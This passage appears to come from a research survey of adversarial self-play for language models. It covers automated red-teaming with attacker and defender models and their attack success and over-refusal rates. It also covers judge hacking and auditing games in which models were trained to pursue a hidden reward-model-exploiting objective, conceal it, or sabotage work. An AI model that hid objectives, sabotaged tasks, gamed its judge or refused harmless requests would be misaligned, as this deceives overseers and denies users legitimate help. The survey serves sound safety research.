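On Qwen3-8B-Base, DiagEvo averaged 72.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 67.8% for R-Zero. With neither the record of mistakes nor the vote-lead rule, label accuracy fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth. On the same fifth-round questions, label accuracy was 72% with the record and 75% with both. People had checked the reference answers used to measure label accuracy, so these figures are probably more reliable than R-Zero's.

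The repair delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. DiagEvo's mathematics average peaked in the fifth round and fell to 71.4% by the seventh, whereas a version without the record of mistakes peaked in the third. The researchers also used 600 labelled questions to tune the system and choose which round's model to keep. Without labelled questions, a developer might not notice that the model was getting worse.

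### Legibility and robustness

The experiments described here show gains in capability, but none tested whether the solver's work became easier for people or weaker models to check. The solver's reward usually depends only on its final answer, so its solutions could become harder to check, as a prover's solutions did when Kirchner and colleagues trained it for correctness alone.

Zhao and colleagues report that when their solver wrote programs, it often added comments that looked like step-by-step plans, which might help a reader. They also report that the version based on Llama-3.1-8B occasionally produced reasoning they found concerning, which they called an "uh-oh moment". Neither observation measures legibility, but the second shows that a reward for correct answers does not limit what a model writes before it reaches them.

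There is also little evidence about robustness. Jiang and colleagues found that OPT-Zero worked with optimization software it hadn't trained on, but this tests skill transfer rather than resistance to attack. A generator in these games searches for tasks that are hard for the solver, and isn't directly rewarded for getting a wrong answer accepted. Python and Gurobi don't change during training, so the games can't make them harder to fool. Where the solver votes on its own answers, the closest measure of the referee's reliability is label accuracy, which fell.

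*J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge along with the generator and solver, which makes it more like a prover-verifier game. Researchers could test whether such a judge also becomes harder to fool by freezing it and training a separate attacker against it, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their verifiers. They could run the same test on SPELL's verifier.

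## Attackers and defenders trained together

An attacker earns reward for drawing harmful replies out of another model, the defender, whereas a problem generator earns it for tasks that are hard to solve. Developers hope to use these attacks to find and fix weaknesses before outsiders exploit them.

The defender can fail by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one that sounds dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The second failure is called *over-refusal*. A model that refuses everything is safe but useless, so the defender needs some reward for answering.

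### From hand-written prompts to trained attackers

At first, people wrote the attacks. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks on models with up to 52 billion parameters. Among models trained with RLHF, larger ones were harder to attack, but size made no difference for the other types of model.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to write questions that might draw offensive replies from a chatbot. The attacker and the chatbot were both based on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, and a smaller classifier flagged offensive replies. With only a simple prompt, the attacker produced half a million questions, of which 3.7% drew an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning raised the rate to over 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the same word because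 the attacker kept repeating one pattern that worked.

A defender trained on those questions would mostly learn to handle one pattern. Perez and colleagues suggested training the two models jointly, as in a generative adversarial network, so that each fix would push the attacker towards new attacks. For some years, developers usually used a slower process in which they trained an attacker against a fixed model, trained the model on the successful attacks, and started again.

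### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a method first released in 2025. One model plays attacker and defender in turn within a single training run. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it, trying to make a harmful request look more innocent or a harmless one look suspicious while keeping it harmless. The defender sees only the rewritten version. Each role reasons privately before it writes.

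The referee is WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier. It classifies whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender's reward combines two terms, h for avoiding harm and r for refusing only when it should.

| Rewritten request | Reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + r |
| Harmful | Safe reply that doesn't refuse | h − r |
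| Harmful | Harmful reply | −h − r |
| Harmless | Safe, direct answer | h + r |
| Harmless | Refusal | h − r |

The attacker receives the negative of the defender's reward, so this part of the game is zero-sum. It also earns a separate bonus if the rewritten request matches the original in being harmful or harmless. Without this bonus, the attacker could drift from the task it was given.

Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of the game, the defender replies safely to every possible prompt at a Nash equilibrium. In this version, a harmful reply scores −1, a refusal scores 0 and a safe, useful reply can score up to 1. If one prompt still drew a harmful reply, an attacker could send it every time and hold the defender to −1. The defender would then do better by refusing everything, so the players could not have been at an equilibrium.

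The proof covers even prompts that the attacker never sends. But "safe" means safe according to the referee, and training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The proof also assumes that the defender has one fixed reply to each prompt. Language models sample their replies, so for them the proof only shows that the average score for each prompt is at least zero. A defender that gave a harmful reply scoring −1 one time in ten and scored 0.5 the other nine times would still average 0.35.

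The theorem and the system also differ in whether the defender may refuse harmless requests. Liu and colleagues argue that the guarantee carries over unchanged to a game that forbids this, but the proof relies on a defender that can fall back on refusing everything. Without that option, the fallback would have to be a defender that always recognizes harmful requests, which is most of what training is supposed to achieve.

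### What the moving opponent adds

The experiments compare self-play with training each role alone. GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics. An attacker trained alone against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacks. The self-play attacks were also 17.8% more varied by a measure of similarity in meaning. This fits the idea that old attacks become less effective against a defender that keeps learning. But when the researchers removed the private reasoning, self-play produced the least varied attacks, so a defender that keeps learning isn't enough by itself to keep attacks varied.

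Self-play training partly protects the defender. With Qwen2.5-14B, it cut the success rate of attacks from WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, from 74.2% to 37.2%, compared with 50.5% for a defender trained on fixed attacks. The self-play model still answered 96.9% of disguised harmless requests, down from 99.2%, and its win rate in a general comparison with GPT-4o's answers rose slightly, from 36.9% to 38.1%. The paper's headline reduction of up to 95% comes from undisguised requests to Llama-3.1-8B, where only 6.3% of attacks succeeded before training.

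To keep the model useful, the version behind all these results also trained on the original model's helpful answers. Without those answers, self-play cut successful attacks on WildJailbreak further, to 27.2%, but the win rate against GPT-4o fell to 21.0%.

Since a classifier supplied the reward, the defender might have learned only to satisfy that classifier, which is called judge hacking. Liu and colleagues trained another defender with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, and it did slightly better on most of the tests. Attacks also succeeded less often in tests that used other graders, so judge hacking can't explain most of the improvement.

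### AdvGame: two models with different goals

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to Self-RedTeam's use of one model for both roles and to its zero-sum reward. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks under one prompt is unlikely to be safe under another, so their system, AdvGame, trains separate attacker and defender models. Under a zero-sum reward, the attacker gains whenever the defender does badly, so it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer.

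AdvGame instead gives the attacker a specific goal. On harmful requests, the defender should offer safe, related information, and the attacker earns reward when the defender complies. On harmless requests, the defender should comply, and the attacker tries to get it to deflect. Neither player benefits from writing gibberish. The attacker automatically loses if its rewritten request changes the original meaning.

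The referee is a larger language model, such as Qwen2.5-32B, which compares two replies and picks the better one instead of giving each a score. The update then makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. For a prompt x, a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, the defender's loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

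where π is the defender, π_ref is the model it started from, σ turns any number into a probability and β controls how far the defender may move from its starting point. The attacker has the same loss, with pairs of prompts in place of pairs of replies.

With Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame reduced the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 69.6% to 8.5%, while Self-RedTeam reduced it to 41.1% in the same test with the same grader. AdvGame's defender answered 94.4% of the disguised harmless requests, compared with 98.4% for Self-RedTeam and 100% for the original model.

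Compliance fell much more for Llama-3.1-8B, which went from answering 98.8% of those harmless requests to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues describe the overall loss of compliance as slight, but this model now refused almost a third of them. On XSTest, which uses undisguised harmless requests that sound dangerous, the same model answered more often than before (88.0%, up from 84.4%). It had apparently learned to treat the disguise, as well as the content, as a reason to refuse.

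Training the attacker contributed to AdvGame's success, but the form of the referee's verdict mattered more. When the attacker learned only to follow the required format, the rate of successful attacks rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak and barely changed on HarmBench, another standard test (4.7% to 5.1%). Replacing the pairwise referee with one that scored each reply separately raised the two rates to 30.8% and 14.1%.

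### Training the attacker first

Paulus and colleagues also tried GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average, but found it unstable. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that GRPO can work for this game if the attacker gets a head start. When both models begin untrained, the defender soon wins nearly every round, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The defender then has little left to learn from.

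In AdvGRPO, an attacker first trains alone against GPT-4.1. The attacker and a new defender then take turns training, ten steps at a time. GPT-4.1 also scores how far each reply fulfils the harmful request, from 0 to 1. The defender's reward is 1 minus that score on harmful requests and a helpfulness score on harmless ones. The attacker's reward is the harm score plus a score for the quality of its prompt, which provides a training signal even when every attack fails.

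Adding such scores together can let one of them drown out the rest. AdvGRPO therefore first converts each score R to

$$z = \frac{R-\mu}{s}$$

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of that score within the group. A score that varies by only a few hundredths then counts as much as one that swings between 0 and 1, before the researchers apply any weights.

The head start seems to help. Over three runs, attacks on WildJailbreak succeeded 21.8% of the time with it and 32.1% without it, but the runs without it varied so widely that the size of the benefit is uncertain. Training the defender against an attacker with 14 billion parameters instead of 7 billion reduced successful attacks from 31.7% to 21.2%, but it also reduced the share of disguised harmless requests that the defender answered from 95.6% to 88.8%. In AdvGRPO, the attacker never rewrites harmless requests, so the defender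 isn't trained on disguised ones.

Unlike Self-RedTeam's attacker, this one settled on a narrow set of approaches even as its opponent learned. Two techniques for keeping a model's word choices varied did not solve the problem, since an attacker can use different words for the same idea. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies directly.

### Attackers that training did not include

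The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B before and after training, and the share of disguised harmless requests it answered. WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest both contain disguised requests. DAN is a collection of attack prompts that people shared online.

| Method | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 86.4% → 48.9% | 30.3% → 17.9% | 39.0% → 22.2% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
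| AdvGame | 69.6% → 8.5% | 38.6% → 1.2% | 36.3% → 10.3% | 100% → 94.4% |
| AdvGRPO (14B attacker) | 85.9% → 21.2% | 23.7% → 1.7% | 39.3% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 88.8% |

Each row comes from the paper that introduced the method. Small differences between rows mean little, because the papers report different scores even for the untrained model. For example, AdvGRPO looks much better than AdvGame at avoiding over-refusal on XSTest (at least 93.6% of requests answered, against 81.2%), but Bullwinkel and colleagues copied their rivals' scores from the AdvGame paper. The untrained model scored 82.4% in that paper and 95.6% in theirs, so AdvGame lowered the score by only 1.2 points.

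Comparisons within a row are more reliable, and show that protection depends on the kind of attack. AdvGRPO eliminated nearly all successful attacks on WildGuardTest but fewer than half of those on DAN. The difference was larger for AdvGame's Llama model. Its attack success rate fell from 58.6% to 6.4% on WildJailbreak, the source of its training requests, but only from 49.3% to 42.0% on DAN.

Some tests used attacks that adapt to the finished defender. Two methods that repeatedly refine a readable prompt succeeded 7% and 10% of the time against AdvGame's Qwen model, down from 45% and 49%. A method that uses the model's weights to search for effective strings, often unreadable ones, still succeeded 25.3% of the time. Paulus and colleagues note that they trained only against readable attacks. Self-RedTeam did slightly better against the weight-based method, which succeeded 23.4% of the time.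 Self-RedTeam, whose training game lasts a single exchange, did worst against attacks spread over a conversation, which still succeeded 80% of the time against its 7B model, down from 88%.

A defender that beats its training partner has shown that it can handle the prompts this partner tends to write. As with the sets of permitted changes in adversarial training for images, the protection may not extend beyond what the training attacker could try. A new attacker may use another format, pursue a kind of harm that the referee doesn't recognize, or try more often. Perez and colleagues point out that an outside attacker needs only one success, so the defender has to stop every attempt. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be about 63%. Training a new attacker against the finished defender would be a harder test.

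### The case for cooperation

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two models should work together. In its system, WaltzRL, a conversation model drafts a reply, and a feedback model judges whether the draft is unsafe or refuses needlessly. If so, the feedback model writes advice and the conversation model revises the draft. Both models stay in use after training, so an attack has to get past both to succeed.

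A language model judges each draft and revision. The conversation model earns 1 for a reply that is safe and not an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback model's main reward is the improvement it brings about,

$$R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}}$$

which is 1 if its advice repairs a bad reply and −1 if it spoils a good one. It receives this reward only if it also diagnosed the first draft correctly. The feedback model trains alone at first, because once the conversation model improves, there are few bad drafts left to learn from.

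The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B over three sets of attacks and two sets of harmless requests.

| System | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original model with a filter that blocks unsafe content | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| Conversation model trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

The filter stopped many attacks but increased over-refusal, because it can block a reply but not repair it. Training the conversation model alone, with the same reward, accounts for nearly all of the drop in over-refusal and more than half of the drop in successful attacks. Cooperation with the feedback model mainly improves safety, and it adds little overhead on ordinary requests, where the feedback model stepped in only 6.7% of the time.

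Nobody has tested WaltzRL against the adversarial methods under the same conditions. All three papers that trained Llama-3.1-8B measured attack success on WildJailbreak, where the rate fell from 39.0% to 4.6% with WaltzRL, from 58.6% to 6.4% with AdvGame and from 67.5% to 21.4% with Self-RedTeam. Given how far apart the starting rates are, WaltzRL and AdvGame look about equally effective. WaltzRL's over-refusal results for this model are more encouraging than AdvGame's, but the two papers used different tests, and one of those tests resembles WaltzRL's training data.

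The disagreement is also narrower than it sounds, because WaltzRL's cooperating models are both on the defending side and its attacks came from a fixed collection. The claim that an attacker must defeat two models is plausible, but the reported tests also used fixed prompts rather than an attacker trained to mislead the pair. Developers could combine the approaches by training an attacker against the conversation model and its adviser together.

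### Searching for a planted objective

All these tests count only the failures that an attacker finds, because nobody knows how many it misses. An *auditing game* avoids this problem by having a red team plant a fault and a blue team look for it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes an auditing game that Anthropic ran with human teams in 2025. The red team trained a model to do whatever it believed the reward models used in RLHF would rate highly, even when users would not want it. They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors. The model also began exploiting the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits. It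 also learned to conceal the objective when questioned.

Four blue teams, who knew nothing about the objective, investigated the model. The three with access to the model and its training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not. All three successful teams found the small part of the training data that discussed reward models' errors. The fastest used a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into interpretable features, but Marks and colleagues found that simply searching the data by meaning would have worked too.

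An attacker in the training games sees only prompts and replies, roughly as the fourth team did, so the result suggests that it could miss a hidden objective that an insider would find. But one team's failure is weak evidence, and the red team had trained the model to resist questioning. The game may also have been too easy for the other three teams, because a real hidden objective might not be spelled out in a few documents.

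*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a second game, in which a researcher worked with an automated auditor to examine five models. Three had been trained to sabotage Anthropic's work but had not learned to hide it. The researcher identified all five models correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but left that evidence out when it summarized about 2,100 of them.

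*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that human teams can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *AuditBench* therefore provides 56 models on which researchers can test automated auditors repeatedly. The models have 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them, and all have learned not to confess when asked directly.

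## Keeping the two sides balanced during training

The guarantees for debate, prover-verifier games and attacker-defender games describe play at an equilibrium. Two learners may never reach one, even in a very simple game, because each keeps reacting to the other.

### Matching pennies

Two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins if the sides are the same, and the opponent wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time. Let x be the amount by which the matcher's chance of heads exceeds one half, and y the same for the opponent. The matcher then wins with probability

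$$\tfrac12 + 2xy$$

so it should raise x when y is positive and lower it when y is negative. The opponent should do the reverse. If they take turns to follow their gradients, the updates are

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,y_t \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \eta\,x_{t+1}$$

where η sets the step size. The table uses η = 1 and starts with a matcher that slightly overplays heads.

| Round | Matcher's chance of heads | Opponent's chance of heads | Matcher wins |
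|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 70% | 30% | 42% |
| 3 | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 4 | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 30% | 70% | 42% |
| 6 | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| 7 | 70% | 50% | 50% |

The players are back where they started by round 7, but both average exactly 50% heads over each six-round loop. The matcher averages 63% heads over the first 3 rounds, 54% over the first 9 and 50.4% over the first 99.

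*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves that players who take turns in this kind of game keep circling the equilibrium at a bounded distance, provided the steps aren't too large. If they update simultaneously, they spiral outwards. In this example, their distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) per round. With η = 1, the fourth update would put the matcher's chance of heads at −30%, so in practice it would get stuck at zero. *Characterizing Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) cites a proof that the average of simultaneous play still approaches the equilibrium when each player has two options.

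The result about averages is harder to apply to neural networks, because small changes to their weights can affect their play in irregular ways. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) extends the result to some games with this property. The result also requires the payoffs to stay fixed. *Synchronization in Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games Triggers Divergence from Nash Equilibrium* (2024) shows that if the payoffs in matching pennies change in step with the players' cycle, even the average can fail to settle. A judge that learns during training also changes the payoffs, though less regularly.

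Developers usually keep a single model from one point in training, and that model may be anywhere on the loop. To play the average of several versions, a developer would have to store old versions and pick one at random for each task, because averaging their weights isn't the same as averaging their play.

### What a steady win rate can hide

In the table, the matcher's win rate is always 42% or 50%, although its strategy swings from 70% heads to 30% and back. With a few hundred sampled games per round, these changes in win rate could easily be mistaken for noise around a constant rate. A cross-play check, like the one Kenton and colleagues ran on their debaters, would reveal the cycle. The matcher from round 5 wins 58% of the time against the opponent from round 2, but the matcher from round 2 also wins 58% against the opponent from round 5, so the first result isn't evidence of progress.

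Training can also stall because one side wins too often. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker that writes 16 attacks for each harmful request and gets a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. Like the problem solvers, the attacker learns nothing from a group of 16 attacks if they all succeed or all fail.

An overall success rate of 25% could therefore mean that four attacks succeed in every group, in which case every attack contributes to learning, or that the attacker always succeeds on a quarter of the requests and never on the rest, in which case none does. The share of attempts in groups with mixed results is a better measure of balance. In three earlier runs that Tava analysed, about 25% of attacks succeeded and 74% of attempts were in mixed groups, so those games were reasonably balanced.

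When one player always loses, both players can be left with nothing to learn from. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the defender trains on successful attacks and skips its update if there are fewer than four.

The third failure is play that carries no information, as in the prover-verifier equilibrium where the verifier ignores every message. Similarly, a debate judge that effectively picks winners at random gives each side half the wins, so the win rate is balanced, but the judge is no more accurate than it would be without the debate. A developer who has no known answers to measure accuracy against could show the judge arguments from a different question. If the pattern of verdicts hardly changes, the original arguments probably weren't informing the verdicts.

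Game theorists also measure *exploitability*, the total the players could gain if each switched to its best response while the other stayed the same. In the matching pennies table, it stays at 20 or 40 percentage points in every round, which reveals the cycle. But it can miss uninformative play, because it is zero whenever neither side can gain by changing alone, even if the messages are useless.

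### Training against past opponents

A player that trains only against the latest opponent can forget how to beat older ones, so a trick the opponent had abandoned may start working again. One remedy is to save past versions of the opponent and keep training against them. Kirchner and colleagues did this on one side of their game by training each verifier on solutions from earlier provers.

The developer must then decide how often each old opponent should appear. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a general method called *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO):

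1. Play every policy in one side's pool against every policy in the other's, and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Use the table to compute a mixed strategy for each side, which gives every policy in its pool a probability. This could be the Nash equilibrium of the table.
3. Train a new policy for each side against opponents drawn from the other side's mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the pools and repeat.

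In rock-paper-scissors, if each pool starts with only rock, the best response is paper. Once the pools contain rock and paper, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the next response is scissors. With all three in the pools, the equilibrium plays each with probability one third, and no new policy can beat it. A player that responded only to the latest opponent would go from scissors back to rock and repeat the cycle.

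Ordinary self-play and several older methods are special cases of PSRO that use different mixtures of opponents. Putting all the probability on the current opponent gives independent learning, and spreading it evenly over past opponents gives *fictitious play*.

Rock-paper-scissors is also a bad case for PSRO, because the method found the solution only after the pools included every strategy. That would be impractical if the strategies were all possible essays, but Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that many games require only a small share of their strategies. They also warn that a policy trained against the equilibrium mixture may do poorly against opponents outside it, so they give every policy in the pool a minimum probability of being chosen as an opponent.

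The main obstacle for language models is the compute required. Each new policy needs its own training run, and with 20 policies in each of two pools, there are 400 pairings to evaluate.

### Pools of programs

Pools require far fewer resources when the players are short programs. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ASRO, a system in which a language model writes programs for both sides without being trained itself. On the travelling salesman problem, one side's programs generate maps of cities and the other's guide a search for the shortest round trip. The score is the gap, the percentage by which a trip exceeds a reference length, so a 102 km trip has a gap of 2% if the reference is 100 km. ASRO follows the PSRO procedure for eight rounds.

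The researchers compared the full system with versions that lacked a pool. The table shows the average gap, where lower is better.

| Maps used in training | Up to 200 cities | 201–500 | 501–1,000 | Over 1,000 | Random 100-city maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed kind | 0.77% | 1.99% | 3.40% | 4.20% | 0.27% |
| Fixed mixture of five kinds | 0.44% | 1.17% | 2.03% | 3.66% | 0.28% |
| From the latest generator only | 0.30% | 1.06% | 2.22% | 3.50% | 0.22% |
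| From a pool of generators (ASRO) | 0.23% | 0.67% | 1.73% | 2.82% | 0.06% |

Most of the improvement on the smaller benchmark maps came from having an opponent at all, and the pool added more on the larger ones. Ke and colleagues' two sets of results for ASRO differ by up to 0.3 points, so the pool's lead of 0.07 points on the smallest maps could be due to chance. The pool's leads of about half a point or more on maps with over 500 cities are more convincing.

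It is less clear whether the pool is worth the extra computation. When ASRO and the method with one fixed kind of map each had 2,200 seconds, ASRO did better on every group. But with that limit, its gaps on the two groups of larger maps, 2.42% and 3.99%, were larger than the table's gaps for the version that faced only the latest generator. The researchers didn't test that version with the same time limit, so some of the pool's advantage may come from extra computation.

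ASRO also takes at least 40% of its training maps for this problem from an ordinary random generator. With a much smaller share, the solver could overfit to the peculiar maps its opponents produced, and with a much larger share, it benefited less from training against them.

In *COvolve*, Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested how best to use a pool after training. GPT-5.2 wrote increasingly difficult mazes, obstacle courses and traffic scenes, along with programs to navigate them. It wrote each new program for the latest environment, so the program could do worse than older ones in earlier environments. COvolve therefore computes an equilibrium mixture of all the programs and draws one program from the mixture at the start of each attempt.

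For example, suppose the newest program always solves the new maze but solves the old one only 40% of the time, while its predecessor always solves the old maze and never the new one. Using only the newest program gives a worst-case success rate of 40%. Choosing each program half the time raises this to 50%, and choosing the newest 62.5% of the time raises it to 62.5%.

In a simulated town the programs hadn't encountered, the equilibrium mixture scored 0.71, the latest program 0.62 and an even mixture 0.13. The even mixture presumably did badly because it kept using weak early programs. On three standard mazes, the equilibrium mixture and the latest program both scored a perfect 1.00, while the even mixture scored between 0.62 and 0.86. These averages cover only two runs. The driving scores varied enough that the equilibrium mixture's lead over the latest program could be chance, but the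 evidence that both outperform the even mixture is much stronger.

### When every possible speech is a strategy

A debater chooses from far too many speeches to list in a table. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, study how players can still approach an equilibrium by keeping their regret low. *Regret* is the extra reward that a player would have earned by giving the best single reply in every round:

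$$\text{Regret}_T = \max_k \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(k, j_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(x_t, j_t)$$

Here xₜ is the player's reply in round t, jₜ is the opponent's, and u is the payoff. In a zero-sum game, if both players' average regret per round shrinks to zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

The players have access to an *optimization oracle*, which finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. In practice, a language model would stand in for it. But even a perfect oracle isn't enough, because its choices are predictable. In matching pennies, for example, a matcher that always copies the side its opponent has shown most often will lose every round to an opponent that knows this rule.

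The solution is to add a random amount to each reply's past total before choosing the highest. When several replies are nearly tied, the opponent can't predict which one will win. With N possible replies, regret then grows only on the order of

$$\sqrt{T \ln N}$$

If each reply contains 1,000 bits, N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ but ln N is about 693. Ignoring constants, average regret would fall to 0.1 after about 70,000 rounds. This bound is older than the paper. The paper's own algorithm also controls a stricter kind of regret that matters in games that aren't zero-sum.

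The guarantee requires an oracle that finds the best of all N replies after the noise is added. A language model that writes a plausible reply doesn't meet this requirement. The guarantee also requires fixed payoffs, and it applies to average play, so the final round may still be far from equilibrium. Even at equilibrium, the judge's verdict may be wrong.

In a small experiment with the usual QuALITY set-up, Chen and colleagues tested whether noise helps in debates about 100 of the easier questions. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge. The researchers added noise to the judge's scores before showing them to the debaters, made the debaters' word choices more random, or did both. All three changes increased the share of correct verdicts, but only the increase from the combination was statistically significant (p = 0.045 in a one-sided test).

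That is weak evidence, since one of three comparisons could easily reach this threshold by chance. The judge also abstained less often with the combination, which may explain part of the gain. The experiment didn't update any model's weights, so it doesn't show that noise would stabilize debate training.

### Changing the speed of each side

Most experiments that train language models against each other change the pace of learning instead of keeping a full pool. Kenton and colleagues lowered the learning rate, and Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their attacker a head start. If the theory calls for one side to commit first, that side should change slowly enough for the other to respond, as in Guan and Hou's training schedule.

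The number of updates can be a poor guide to how fast each side learns. Tava updates the attacker twice for every defender update, but each attacker update usually contains 64 small steps, compared with about 12 for the defender, and the attacker's peak learning rate is ten times as high.

Freezing the defender made the attacker's writing more uniform. After 12 attacker updates, the average difference between attacks on the same request had fallen to 50% of its starting level with a frozen defender, compared with 89% when the defender kept learning. Tava concludes that the size of the attacker's updates explains little of this narrowing. The results suggest that slowing the defender too much can leave it facing a narrower range of attacks. Each setting had only one run, though, so the exact figures may not hold up.

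Another option is to change the update rule. *Optimistic* gradient methods update each player as if the opponent's last change will continue, which shifts each step towards the equilibrium. In simple zero-sum games, this provably makes the players converge instead of circling, but the proofs don't cover games between large language models.

Sharing weights between the two sides limits these options. It saves memory and keeps the players similar in general ability, but an update to the critic also changes the proposer, so a developer can't freeze one and train the other. With separate models, each side can have its own learning rate, head start and pool. The evidence doesn't clearly favour either design. R-Zero worked worse with shared weights, while Kenton and colleagues' debaters improved with them. A developer who shares weights can still use a frozen copy of the whole model from earlier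 in training as the opponent.
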